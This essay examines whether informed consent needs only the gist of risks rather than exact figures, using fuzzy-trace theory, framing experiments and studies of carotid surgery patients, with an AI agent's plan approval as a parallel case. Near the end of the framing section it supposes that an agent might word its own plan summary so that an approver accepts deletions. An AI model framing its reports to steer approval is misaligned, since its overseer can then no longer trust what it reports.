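# Gist and verbatim understanding as standards for informed approval

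## Informed consent, capacity, and the difference between gist and detail

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily after hearing and understanding what matters about the act. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers before they enrol a volunteer. People who hand work to AI systems now give something similar when they approve a plan before the system carries it out. In all of these settings, people tend to remember the general meaning of the proposal, which psychologists call the gist, and forget most of the details.

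Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation on the carotid artery, in the neck, carries a 2% risk of stroke. By evening she has forgotten the figure, but she remembers that the operation is somewhat risky and that leaving the artery alone is riskier, and she is about to sign the form. Suppose also that an office manager uses an AI agent, a program that carries out chains of actions on its own. The agent has proposed 40 steps for moving the firm's supplier records into a new system, and nothing happens until she approves them. She has read the six-line summary of the plan but has not opened the full list. Programmers already work in roughly this way. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) notes that popular coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have a "plan mode", in which the agent presents a plan that the user can change before it runs.

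Neither woman could pass a quiz on the details. Both could say, more or less, what they are agreeing to.

### The parts of informed consent

Consent is always to an act under some description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a man who lets a physician examine him for testicular cancer has agreed to that touch only as part of a medical examination. The encyclopedia treats informed consent chiefly as a condition of legitimacy. A substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is impermissible without her informed consent, even when her physicians recommend the intervention and it would benefit her.

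*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), an encyclopedia entry on the term's meaning, lists the five elements into which writers on bioethics usually divide it. Disclosure is what the person seeking consent tells the other person. Understanding is what the other person takes in. Voluntariness means that nobody else controls the decision, for instance by threats. Capacity (many American writers say "competence") is the ability to make the decision. Authorisation is the act of giving permission, which Beauchamp and Faden insist is more than yielding to a proposal or going along with it.

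They also warn against treating a list of the parts of informed consent as a definition, because the phrase has two meanings and an approval can fit one without fitting the other. In the first sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. In the second, it is an approval that counts under an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may be able to give the first but not the second. The office manager could easily have given only the second. Her click counts because the firm has put her in charge of the records, whether or not she authorised the 40 steps with substantial understanding.

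Beauchamp and Faden chose the word "substantial" in that definition to avoid two bad standards. Nobody could ever meet a standard of full disclosure and complete understanding, while treating a signature as enough would rob the term of its moral point because everybody would qualify. Medical practice has tended to be too lax. In a 1982 survey that they cite, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when explaining what informed consent meant to them, and only 9% mentioned the patient's making a choice in response to a related question. Most seem to have thought of it as the doctor explaining things.

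### What to tell, what a person can understand, and what she does understand

Discussions of consent often conflate three questions: what the patient must be told, what she must be able to understand, and what she must actually have understood by the time she agrees. The answers can differ, and a claim about gist may be right for one question and wrong for another.

The Stanford entry describes three legal standards for disclosure. The professional standard requires a doctor to mention what doctors conventionally mention. The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard requires whatever this particular patient would find pertinent, given her own, possibly eccentric, view of what matters in life. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard. None of the three requires doctors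 to disclose every fact. Beauchamp and Faden speak of "material" risks, which are those a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives.

Capacity concerns ability. It is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, gives the four abilities that legal standards generally embody, together with the task that shows each one:

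- Understanding is the ability to grasp the fundamental meaning of what the physician has said.
- Appreciation is the ability to acknowledge that the information applies to oneself, including one's illness and the likely results of each option.
- Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences and to give reasons for preferring one.
- Expressing a choice is the ability to indicate clearly which option one wants.

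Understanding and appreciation can look alike to an observer, but a patient can understand the facts about her condition without believing that they apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* illustrates the difference with an elderly woman whose feet are gangrenous. She can repeat that her surgeons want to amputate and that they think she may die otherwise, yet she also talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

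Capacity is specific to a decision, so someone with moderate dementia may be able to make one choice but not another. There is less agreement about how much ability a decision requires. Appelbaum writes that in practice the test becomes stricter as the likely consequences become more serious, and he defends this "sliding scale" as sensible policy. Critics reply that higher stakes do not change a person's abilities. That is true, but it does not show that the same chance of a mistake is tolerable at every level of risk. Nearly everyone in the field also accepts that most ordinary adults must count as capable most of the time, so a standard of understanding that most of them would fail is too strict.

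Appelbaum advises clinicians to test understanding by having the patient explain her condition and the treatment in her own words. A patient who says "I could have a stroke from this, though probably I won't" shows that she knows what the risk means, which repeating "two per cent" would not show. Appelbaum does not write in terms of gist, but his "fundamental meaning" comes close to it. He lists what the patient should be able to paraphrase: her condition, the nature and purpose of the treatment, its possible benefits and risks, and the same for the alternatives, including doing nothing. A patient could grasp the gist of some of these and not of others.

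A capable person may still fail to understand, because she didn't listen or because the explanation was poor. Understanding can also exist without disclosure, as when the patient is a specialist in the disease. The office manager clearly has the capacity to understand the plan, but she took in little of it. If the 40 steps are one click away, the agent's makers can say that they disclosed everything, but it is still unclear how much of the plan she had to take in.

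Research ethicists usually hold that valid consent requires a participant to understand everything researchers must disclose to her. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, call this the standard view and find versions of it in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and most of the scholarly literature. In a 2001 survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and a further 40% were unsure. In the same survey, 64% did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If the standard view is right, many trials have gone ahead without valid consent, yet hardly anyone in the field has reacted as though that were so.

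Millum and Bromwich argue against the view with a pair of cases. In both, a drug has four risks, and a researcher tells a volunteer about two of them and adds that there may be others as yet unknown. He understands all of this and agrees. In the first case, the researcher knows of only those two risks. In the second, she also knows of a third but doesn't mention it. The volunteer's understanding is the same in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first, so the problem in the second must lie in what the researcher did. On their account, disclosure protects the volunteer from a kind of illegitimate control by the person who wants his consent. Understanding is required for a different reason, which is that he needs it to perform the act of consenting. He must know that he is giving consent, how to exercise his right to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to.

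The two cases show that secrecy can spoil consent by itself, but they show less about how much a person must understand. Someone who favours a demanding standard can accept the verdict on the dishonest researcher and still hold that a volunteer who has missed a known and serious risk has not properly agreed to take it. The phrase "what he is consenting to" is also ambiguous, because a person can know a plan as a six-line summary or as a list of 40 steps.

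### Gist and verbatim representations

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store two kinds of representation in parallel and mostly use the vaguer one to make decisions. A verbatim representation is a memory of the exact wording or numbers, such as "2%". A gist representation is the bottom-line meaning a person draws from the information, such as "this operation carries some risk". The theory's proponents reject the idea that gist is what is left once the details have faded, or a lazy substitute for them. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, a recent application of the theory to flu vaccination, describes gist as the integrated, meaningful essence of information and expressly denies that it is an impulsive reaction or a mental shortcut.

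Reyna's example of a woman who learns that her lifetime risk of breast cancer is 22.2% shows why the distinction matters for consent. Her risk is low in the sense that she has an almost 78% chance of never having the disease, but high in the sense that it is about twice the average woman's risk of 11.3%. Both gists are faithful to the number, so which one she needs depends on her situation. If she is deciding whether to ask for extra screening, she probably needs the comparison with other women. If she has begun to live as though the diagnosis were certain, she needs to understand that the disease is unlikely.

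A patient can remember a verbatim fact without any useful gist. She might recite "22.2%" correctly and have no idea whether to worry. More often, a patient forgets the figure but remembers "about double the usual risk". A recall test would pass the first patient and fail the second, even though the second seems better placed to decide.

Gists vary in precision. A categorical gist is the coarsest and separates some from none, or safe from risky. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* gives the example of a choice between two responses to a disease outbreak, one that is certain to save a fixed number of people and one that is a gamble. At the categorical level, these become "some people will be saved" and "some people will be saved or no people will be saved". An ordinal gist ranks the options, as in "surgery is less risky than no surgery".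 Exact quantities belong to the verbatim level. The flu vaccination study deliberately used rough categories, asking people whether the vaccine's overall risk to them was none, low, medium or high.

The level of gist matters in practice. If the carotid patient knows only that the operation carries some risk, the categorical gist gives her no reason to choose between it and doing nothing, which also carries some risk. The ordinal gist, that the operation is safer, gives her a reason to choose it. It still does not tell her how much safer the operation is, which she might want to know if the recovery were long and painful. The office manager has the same difficulty. "This plan changes some records" is true of nearly any plan she might see, including one that deletes half of them. Researchers have begun to apply the distinction between gist and verbatim detail to automated systems. *Impact of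 gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* starts from the premise that literal data about a system's output are not enough for users to understand what the output means, and it tests whether a gist-based tutorial improves their decisions.

### Two questions about gist

A patient or an approver may have the right gist, at a suitable level of precision, but have forgotten or never known the details. Whether her approval is informed depends on what consent is for, a question that psychology can inform but cannot settle. Even defenders of the standard view need not require exact figures. On Millum and Bromwich's charitable reading, the research codes require something like a grasp of the approximate size and likelihood of the most common and most serious harms. That is well short of verbatim knowledge, but rather more than knowing only that there is "some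 risk".

Even the gist can be hard to understand. The cancer patients who believed that their trial treatment was already proven had misunderstood the gist, not just a detail. People who approve AI plans face obstacles of their own. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. The same practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it. These questions concern the gist of a plan, but caring about them does not ensure that practitioners know the answers.

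If few people can meet an adequate standard of understanding, we must either declare much existing consent invalid or lower the standard. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who faced this problem after agreeing on the facts that a person must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all of those facts, even after review and retesting. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who had failed to understand them.

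## How fuzzy-trace theory explains decisions made on gist

The biobank panel had to decide what to do about people who had not understood every fact on its list. Fuzzy-trace theory gives some reason to think that many of them can still decide well. According to the theory, most adults choose using the least detailed gist that distinguishes the options rather than exact facts, even when they remember them. They also need a value to judge which option is better. They can still make mistakes when one class of events includes another, as in most judgments of risk.

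### Storing the wording and the meaning separately

Reyna and Brainerd proposed that people form memories of meaning and of exact words in parallel, whereas psychologists of language had assumed that a listener extracts the meaning from the words and then discards the words. *A new intuitionism* (Reyna, 2012) reviews the evidence. If an experimenter flashes the word "doctor" too briefly for people to register it, they still respond faster to "nurse", so they have picked up some of the meaning without a memory of the word. Nonsense syllables leave a quickly fading memory of their surface form but no gist.

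Reyna and her colleague Kiernan tested whether gist comes from verbatim memory. Participants read sentences such as "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table". They then had to recognise these sentences on a list that also contained new ones consistent with their meaning, such as "The bird is under the table". If gist came from verbatim memory, remembering the original sentences should have made people more likely to accept the new one. The researchers found no such link soon after the reading, but they did find one a week later, because by then people were judging both old and new sentences by their gist. When the researchers repeated the sentences and tested people sooner, the link was negative, because a fresh memory of the wording helped people reject sentences they had never seen.

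*How People Make Decisions That Involve Risk* (Reyna, 2004) reports that in task after task, the accuracy of people's reasoning was also unrelated to the accuracy of their memory for the facts. Herbert Simon and many psychologists after him had thought that the small capacity of working memory limits how well people reason. Poor memory sometimes even helped. The experimenters designed one set of problems so that the numbers suggested a wrong answer and the qualitative gist supported the right one, and people reasoned better once the numbers were removed. This shows that details can interfere with reasoning, but because the numbers were meant to mislead, it is little evidence of how often they do.

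Surgical patients can also remember the meaning of information without its exact wording. Reyna and the surgeon Allan Hamilton found that many patients misremembered the percentages for their treatment options but generally remembered that going without surgery was riskier than having it.

These findings are about people who, like the carotid patient, were shown the facts. The office manager never read the 40 steps, so her gist comes only from the summary. If the summary leaves out a step that deletes records, she has neither a gist nor a verbatim memory of that step.

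### The coarsest gist that settles the choice

People extract several gists from the same information, some coarser than others. Reyna claims that adults try the categorical gist first and move to a more precise one only if it doesn't distinguish between the options. She calls this the fuzzy-processing preference.

A pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 shows how this works. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, uses them to compare her theory with its rivals. The first choice is between:

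- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

Many people choose A and then D. B is worth more on average (0.89 × $1 million + 0.10 × $5 million = $1.39 million), but a cautious person may reasonably prefer the certainty of A. Choosing both A and D, however, conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. C and D are the same as A and B, except that an 89% chance of $1 million in each is replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. According to the theory, making the same change to both options should not reverse anyone's preference.

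Reyna attributes the reversal to a change in the level of gist people use. In categorical gist, A is "some money" and B is "some money or no money", which distinguishes them and favours A. C and D are both "some money or no money", so people have to use the ordinal gist, "less money" against "more money", which favours D.

In this account, the 1% chance of nothing has a large effect on the choice even though it is small. Reyna argues that at the categorical level, people represent an outcome as possible and leave out how probable it is. A patient who thinks about stroke this way would treat a 2% risk and a 22% risk alike until she had to compare them, as the carotid patient must. Someone who compares "some risk" with "no risk" has no such reason to consider how large the risk is.

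Reyna regards gist as a mature way of thinking because people rely on it more as they grow up. Offered a choice between five prizes for certain and an even chance of ten, adults take the five, while young children tend to prefer the gamble because they weigh the number of prizes against the odds. Adults also don't ask how many bullets are in the gun before refusing to play Russian roulette, because the categorical gist is all they need to decide.

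But relying on meaning also produces errors that young children avoid. In an example Reyna gives, Paul and Harry are friends, and so are Harry and Sam. When asked whether Paul and Sam must also be friends, young children correctly say no. Older children more often say yes, because they know more about how friendship usually works. So the evidence from development supports the claim that experience makes people rely more on gist, but it does not establish that decisions based on gist are better.

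### The same number can give different gists

A 20% chance of rain is low, but a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. The difference comes from what people know about rain and heart attacks, and arithmetic on the 20% could not produce it.

The gist of a risk also depends on what it is compared with. *A Theory of Medical Decision Making and Health* (Reyna, 2008) applies the theory to medical risks, where a 12% risk looks high beside 4% and low beside 20%. Women who had guessed that a risk was 46% saw the figure of 13% as low when they heard it, because they compared it with their guess.

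Rounding down matters for very small risks. In an experiment that Reyna cites, people were willing to pay more for safer tyres when told that the tyres halved the risk of injury than when given the risks as 0.0000030 and 0.0000060. On her reading, people who saw the decimals treated both risks as practically nil, so they saw no reason to pay for the difference. People told only that the risk was halved could not see how small it was to begin with. When the risks were low but not as tiny, the format made no difference.

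A doctor can therefore influence a patient's gist without saying anything false, by choosing which comparison to mention, as with the 22.2% risk of breast cancer.

### Values, and why wording changes choices

People need values as well as a gist to make a choice. Someone who put no value on human life could understand the descriptions "some people will be saved" and "no people will be saved" and still have no preference. In Reyna's theory, people keep simple principles in long-term memory, such as "saving some people is better than saving none", and the situation prompts them to retrieve one.

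The Asian disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, demonstrates a framing effect, a change of preference that comes only from a change of wording. Participants are told that an unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people. Some choose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one with a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Most prefer the certain programme. Other participants choose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people die, and under the other there is a 1/3 probability that nobody dies and a 2/3 probability that 600 die. Most of these participants prefer the gamble.

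When the options are described in terms of people saved, the categorical gist is "some saved" against "some saved or none saved". Saving some is better than saving none, which favors the certain option. When they are described in terms of deaths, the gist is "some die" against "some die or none die". Nobody dying is better than some people dying, which favors the gamble. Each gist is faithful to its description, and neither group has misunderstood the problem, but the different wordings led them to retrieve different principles.

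If the theory is right, making the "none saved" outcome less important should weaken the framing effect. Reyna reports that the effect disappears when experimenters tell people their choice will be repeated many times. Over many repetitions, the gamble will almost certainly save some people, so "none saved" is no longer a realistic outcome.

The exact numbers still have some influence. Reyna holds that people process something like the expected value alongside the gist, and that this value strengthens or weakens the preference the gist supports. If the gamble offered a 1/3 probability of saving 630 people instead of 600, its expected value would be 210 lives, compared with 200 for the certain option, and people would prefer the certain option less strongly.

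Gist can also make choices more consistent. A patient may hear that an operation has an 80% survival rate and later that it has a 20% mortality rate. If she sees that these have the same gist, she should make the same choice both times. Similarly, the framing effect in the disease problem is weaker when the same person answers both versions, because some people notice that the versions are equivalent. A patient who hears only one version doesn't get the chance to compare the two.

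### When one class of events contains another

Some errors remain even if a person has the right facts and knows the right principle. Suppose a bag holds ten blue tokens and five red ones, all plastic. Asked whether there are more blue tokens or more plastic tokens, children as old as ten say blue, and adults take a surprisingly long time to answer. They compare the two classes that don't overlap, blue and red, and lose track of the larger class that includes both.

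A risk has this structure because it is the number of bad outcomes divided by a total that includes them. The usual mistake is to overlook the total, which Reyna calls denominator neglect. In 2003, 17 of the roughly 25,000 people who had received the smallpox vaccine had heart problems. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but the 17 are easier to think about than the 25,000, and many people formed the gist that the vaccine was risky.

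Training does not eliminate the problem. Reyna and her colleagues gave the same question to 82 physicians, 34 other health care professionals, 93 health educators and 258 high school students. In the question, a disease affects 10% of people, and a test correctly identifies 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who do not. Participants had to say whether a patient who tests positive has closer to a 30% or a 70% chance of having the disease.

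In a group of 1,000 people, the disease affects 100, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 900 healthy people, 180 also test positive. Only 80 of the 260 people who test positive have the disease, or about 31%. Most participants chose 70%. Since guessing would have got half of the answers right, they were making a systematic mistake.

Reyna calls such errors bookkeeping errors, rather than products of poor logic or an overloaded memory, and says that people easily avoid them when someone helps them keep the classes apart. Here that would mean showing the healthy people who test positive as a separate group. This matters for consent because a patient can draw a simple but wrong gist from correct numbers and be confident in it.

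### Physicians judging chest pain

If experienced people rely on gist, experts should use less information than novices and still decide better. Lloyd and Reyna (2006), in *Physician decision making and cardiac risk*, tested this with nine hypothetical patients at three levels of cardiac risk. They compared groups of students and physicians with different levels of knowledge of the field, and checked their decisions against guidelines.

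The more knowledgeable groups were better at telling levels of risk apart, relied on fewer dimensions of information, and drew sharper all-or-none distinctions between possible decisions. Roughly speaking, an expert asked whether the patient was in immediate danger of a heart attack, and sent the patient to hospital or home accordingly.

Despite their knowledge, the physicians made errors about overlapping classes. The probability that a patient has coronary disease or is having a heart attack must include three groups: patients with both, patients with only coronary disease, and patients with only a heart attack. Physicians tended to give the same figure for "either" as for coronary disease alone, which leaves out patients with only a heart attack. They knew that such patients existed, but they were thinking of the typical heart attack patient, who has coronary disease.

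The study is good evidence that good judgment does not require a precise analysis of many dimensions, but it is weaker evidence about patients. The physicians could ignore most of the information because years of practice had taught them which parts mattered. A patient who attends to one or two facts may pick the wrong ones, so she depends on someone else to choose them for her. Comparing experts with students also does not establish that using fewer dimensions made the experts better, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

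### Prospect theory's rival account

Framing effects are evidence for gist only if it explains them better than a theory based on numbers does. Tversky and Kahneman explained them with prospect theory, in which people respond to the numbers but perceive them in a distorted way. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the value of a prospect that pays *x* with probability *p* as *w(p)v(x)*. The function *w* gives too much weight to low probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. The function *v* flattens out as gains or losses grow, so the second hundred lives saved add less than the first. It is also steeper for losses than for gains.

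A simple value curve can produce the framing effect without any gist of "some" or "none". If the value of saving a number of people is the square root of that number, and probabilities are undistorted, then saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14.1. A 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the certain option has the higher value. When the outcomes are counted as deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth −20 and a 2/3 chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value.

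Reyna and Brainerd looked for cases in which the theories' predictions differ. In one series of experiments, they replaced numbers with vague words. One version replaced the numbers of people, so the choice was between "some saved" and a 1/3 probability of saving "many" with a 2/3 probability of saving none. Another replaced the probabilities, and a third replaced both. The framing effect persisted in all three versions and was largest in the third, which had no numbers to distort.

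A defender of prospect theory can answer that "saved" and "die" still lead people to think about gains or losses, and that losses still weigh more heavily. Reyna accepts that this could explain why the effect survives, but argues that its growth is much harder to explain.

Their other test concerns the zero outcome, the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. In standard prospect theory, zero outcomes have zero value, so removing this part should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory it is the most important part, because it supplies the "none" in the comparison between some and none. Reyna and Brainerd moved it into the background information, so that participants chose between "200 saved" and "a 1/3 probability of 600 saved". The framing effect nearly disappeared. When they instead moved the other part of the gamble into the background and left the zero outcome on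 display, the effect grew. Other researchers have replicated the disappearance in several languages.

### The dispute over incomplete descriptions

The standard disease problem describes its certain option incompletely, a flaw that favours neither theory. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. A reader might reasonably take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which makes the certain option more attractive. "400 people will die" might likewise mean that at least 400 will die, which makes it less attractive. Someone who read the descriptions this way would have good reason to switch between the options. Critics therefore suspected that framing effects came from the gaps in the descriptions, and several earlier studies, most of them small, found no effect once both options were fully described.

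Reyna partly answers the critics with her experiments on the zero outcome. The instructions gave participants any information missing from the options, and she tested them afterwards to check that they knew it. The criticism still applies to the standard problem and to any consent form that mentions only one side of an outcome.

In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) varied whether the description of each option mentioned only its good side, only its bad side, or both. This gives nine combinations for each wording, and 81 ways to pair a version about gains with a version about losses. They tested all 81 pairings on 906 online participants and 521 students. The framing effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on the pairing. To their surprise, some of it remained when both options were described completely, although only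 97 people took part in that comparison.

DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, as he reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the share of choices in which participants took the gamble, with the descriptions in the terms of the original disease problem.

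| What the options mention | Wording about gains | Wording about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problem: one side of the certain option, both sides of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| No zero outcome ("200 saved" against "1/3 chance 600 saved"; "400 die" against "2/3 chance 600 die") | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Only the zero outcome of the gamble ("200 saved" against "2/3 chance none saved"; "400 die" against "1/3 chance none die") | 11.3% | 82.3% |

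Reyna would expect the results for descriptions that omit the zero outcome and for those that give only the zero outcome, but the result for complete descriptions is a problem for her theory. A complete description of the certain option includes both "some saved" and "some not saved", so fuzzy-trace theory implies that the comparisons with the gamble should cancel out and leave no framing effect. DeKay tried three versions of the theory, and none predicted the effect he found. He needed three because Reyna and her co-author had not specified how people rank "some people will not be saved" against "no people will be saved", a gap that makes the theory harder to refute.

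A rival called the explicated valence account did somewhat better. It holds that people notice whether an option sounds wholly good, mixed or wholly bad. They therefore prefer "200 saved", which sounds good, to a mixed gamble, but prefer the gamble to "400 die", which sounds bad. In its original form, this account also predicts no framing effect for complete descriptions. DeKay repaired it by assuming that a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved" feels less extreme than "no people will be saved". He estimated its score at only −0.23, on a scale where "no people will be saved" scores −1 and "200 people will be saved" scores +1. A complete description of the certain option averages the +1 and the −0.23, so it scores about +0.39 and still sounds slightly good. When the wording is about deaths, the complete description scores about −0.39. The certain options in the standard problem score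 +1 and −1, so the framing effect for complete descriptions should be about 39% of the standard one. In raw percentages, the effect was 9.9 points for complete descriptions and 23.7 points for the standard problem, a ratio of about 42%.

That fit is less impressive than it looks, because DeKay estimated these scores from the same data and had not preregistered this version of the account. But the account also fit the 2024 samples well with the same scores. DeKay concludes that theories in this area should be less categorical and allow for degrees of good and bad.

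### What is left for consent

Most of this dispute is about which coarse impression people use. Fuzzy-trace theory and the valence account both say that people choose based on something vaguer than the numbers, and both explain choices better than prospect theory does when the descriptions vary. The exception is the idea that people read "200" as "at least 200", which assumes that they reason about quantities. It cannot explain an effect that remains when the descriptions are complete. It seems safe to say that people often choose based on a qualitative impression, but it is less certain that they use the coarsest category available, as Reyna believes.

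Complete descriptions are useful whichever theory is right. They cut the framing effect by more than half, and a doctor only has to add one clause, as in "two patients in a hundred have a stroke, and 98 do not". But even with complete descriptions, people still chose the gamble about ten more times in every hundred choices when the wording was about losses rather than gains.

These experiments probably exaggerate how easily wording could sway the carotid patient. The options in the experiments were equal on average, so participants had no numerical reason to prefer either one, and wording could easily affect their choice. The patient's choice between a 2% risk and a 22% risk is much clearer. The participants were also deciding about strangers and imaginary investments. When the options are close, though, a patient could understand the gist correctly and agree to an operation they would have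 refused if the surgeon had described the same facts differently.

Whether that invalidates her consent again depends on what consent is for. If consent must express a settled preference, a correct gist does not guarantee one. If she only has to know what she is permitting, she does know, and any complaint is about the surgeon's wording. The office manager has more reason to worry about wording, because the agent seeking her approval may also have written the summary, and it could describe the same plan as "keeps 9,800 of the 10,000 supplier records" or "deletes 200 supplier records."

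## The argument that informed consent needs the gist and not the details

Researchers in Leicester, England, asked patients waiting for carotid surgery what they remembered about its risks. Hardly any had the figures right, and the researchers concluded that most did not understand what they had agreed to. Reyna and Hamilton argued instead that a patient can get the figure badly wrong and still give informed consent, provided she remembers its gist.

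### What the Leicester patients remembered

Carotid endarterectomy is surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. It lowers a patient's long-term risk of stroke but can itself cause one. Doctors know fairly well how large the risk is with and without surgery, so researchers can check patients' beliefs against the facts.

In *Patients' ability to recall risk associated with treatment options* (1999), Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues surveyed 73 patients on the waiting list who had already seen a vascular surgeon. (Andrew Lloyd of Leicester is not the F. J. Lloyd who studied physicians with Reyna.) The surgeons had explained the procedure carefully, using figures from their own unit's records and from large trials. Of the 56 patients who replied, only one could recall every risk he had heard about.

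The surgeons had put the risk of a stroke from the operation at 2%, but patients' estimates ranged from 0% to 65%, with a mean of 10%. The risk of a stroke without surgery was 22%, and patients' estimates ranged from 22% to 100%, with a mean of 57%. On average, patients greatly overestimated both risks, and none underestimated the risk without surgery. When the researchers asked again the day before surgery, patients' estimates of the surgical risk had tripled.

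*The Role of Risk and Benefit Perception in Informed Consent for Surgery* (Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues, 2001), a separate paper, covers 71 patients awaiting the same operation. The researchers questioned them a month after their first consultation, and questioned some of them again the day before surgery. This time they also asked about benefits, and found that patients had unreasonably high expectations of the operation. Estimates of operative risk again ranged from 0% to 65%. This suggests that the two samples may overlap, so it is safer not to count the papers as independent findings.

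Surgical patients sometimes remember more. Among 414 patients in *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery*, 94% fully recalled their diagnosis and 56% the possible complications, though older patients did worse than younger ones. The Leicester researchers had asked for percentages, which are probably harder to remember than the complications themselves.

### Reyna and Hamilton's argument

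Lloyd and his colleagues treated a wrong figure as a sign that the patient had not understood. Reyna and Hamilton (2001), in *The Importance of Memory in Informed Consent for Surgical Risk*, which appeared a few pages later in the same issue of the same journal, argued from fuzzy-trace theory instead. Reyna has repeated the argument since, and its steps are these:

1. A patient gives informed consent only if she understands the information that matters to her decision.
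2. Adults decide on the gist of a risk, even when they remember the exact figure.
3. People store the gist and the figure separately, so a patient can lose one and keep the other.
4. What matters about the operative risk is its categorical gist, that the operation carries some risk.
5. A patient who recalls 10% still has that gist, and a patient who recalls 0% does not.

It follows that the patient who recalls 10% has given informed consent and the patient who recalls 0% has not. A memory test would rank them the other way round, since 0% is two points from the true figure of 2% and 10% is eight points away. Wilhelms and Reyna (2013), in *Effective Ways to Communicate Risk and Benefit*, accept that 0% is the more accurate figure, but say that the patient who recalls it cannot give truly informed consent.

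That verdict seems right. She believes she is running no risk, so she has not agreed to run one. If she has a stroke during the operation, she can fairly say that she never knowingly accepted the danger, even though the surgeon told her about it.

The verdict on the patient who recalls 10% needs more support. Wilhelms and Reyna call getting the gist "the essential element of informed consent", but an element can be essential without being sufficient. The example of the patient who recalls 0% shows that consent fails without the gist, not that the gist is enough.

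The step from how people decide to what they ought to know is also weaker than it looks. If most patients decided by how confident the surgeon seemed, it would not follow that the surgeon's confidence is all they need to understand. Reyna and Hamilton need the further claim that people who decide on gist decide well. The evidence for that claim is respectable, but some of the best comes from physicians who were judging chest pain and had years of practice in picking out what matters.

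Supporters of the gist standard could instead argue that a standard most ordinary adults would fail is too strict. Under a rule requiring full recall, the Leicester surgeons could have operated on only one of 56 patients. This is a good argument against requiring full recall, but it doesn't justify requiring patients to understand only that there is "some risk", because there are many standards in between.

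Even the line between no risk and some risk depends on a judgment about size. In *Supporting Health and Medical Decision-Making* (2022), Reyna and several colleagues say that an informed decision includes the important categorical outcomes, such as the "nonnegligible possibility" of dying in surgery, and leaves out minutiae. A patient who remembers a 2% risk of death as zero has missed something that matters, but she would not have if the risk were one in ten million. Between those figures, somebody must decide which risks a patient may treat as zero, and will need the numbers to do it. Reyna and her colleagues propose that research teams make such judgments with advice from patients.

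The kind of harm also matters. The Leicester surgeons quoted 2% as the risk of a stroke. Reyna called it a risk of death when she restated the argument in 2008, and her article with Wilhelms calls it a risk of life-threatening complications. The change doesn't affect the comparison between 0% and 10%, but it changes what the patient has to understand. Many people survive a stroke with a disability, and some patients would rather die than live with a severe one. A patient could know that the operation carries "some risk" without knowing what a stroke would do to her.

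Reyna and her colleagues want doctors to give patients the gist, explain why it is the gist, and keep the facts behind it available, so their argument doesn't justify telling patients less.

### Four patients compared

Suppose a surgeon tells four patients that the risk of a stroke is 2% from the operation and 22% without it. The patients are invented, but every figure they recall is within the range of answers from Leicester. Beth's figures are the Leicester averages, and Dora's are the highest anyone gave. The table compares only the two figures, as though a successful operation removed all later risk of stroke.

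| Patient | Recalled risk from surgery | Recalled risk without surgery | Total numerical error | Knows that surgery carries some risk? | Ranks surgery as the safer option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 0% | 22% | 2 points | No | Yes |
| Beth | 10% | 57% | 43 points | Yes | Yes |
| Carol | 65% | 57% | 98 points | Yes | No |
| Dora | 65% | 100% | 141 points | Yes | Yes |

Anne is by far the best informed if we judge by numerical error, but she is the only one who thinks the operation is perfectly safe. The test of categorical gist corrects this, as Reyna and Hamilton wanted. But it also passes Carol, who believes that the operation will more likely than not give her a stroke and that she would be safer without it. If knowing that there is some risk is enough, Carol's consent is as good as Beth's.

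Fuzzy-trace theory has a principled answer to this. Both of Carol's options carry some risk, so to choose between them she needs the ordinal gist (which risk is greater), and she has it backwards. The same answer supports the original verdict on the patient who recalls 10%. Nobody in Leicester put the risk without surgery below 22%, so anyone there who put the operative risk at 10% ranked the two risks correctly.

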